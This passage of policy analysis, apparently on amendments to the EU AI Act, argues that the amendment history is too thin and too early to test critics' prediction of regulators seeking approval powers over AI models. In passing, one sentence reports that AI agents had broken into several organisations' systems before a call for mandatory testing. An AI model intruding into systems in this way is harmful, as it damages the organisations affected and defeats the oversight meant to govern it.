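This is too little evidence to establish a trend. Counting the changes gives a tenfold cut in the compute threshold the same weight as a change in who must mark AI-generated images. Many of the changes also came from a single negotiation, in which each side gave up some points to win others, so they are not independent evidence.

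The absence of an approval rule also does not show that the critics are wrong, because only Parliament and the Council could have added one, and they have amended the Act once. If each amendment had a one in five chance of introducing approval, there would still have been an 80% chance of seeing none so far.

Timing is an even bigger problem in using this history to test the critics' prediction. The critics expect officials to ask for more power once they have access to models, but the Commission could not demand access until August 2026, after nearly all of these changes. The joint call for mandatory testing came later, in September. By then AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems, which would have been reason enough for the call, and the Commission had not announced any formal evaluations.
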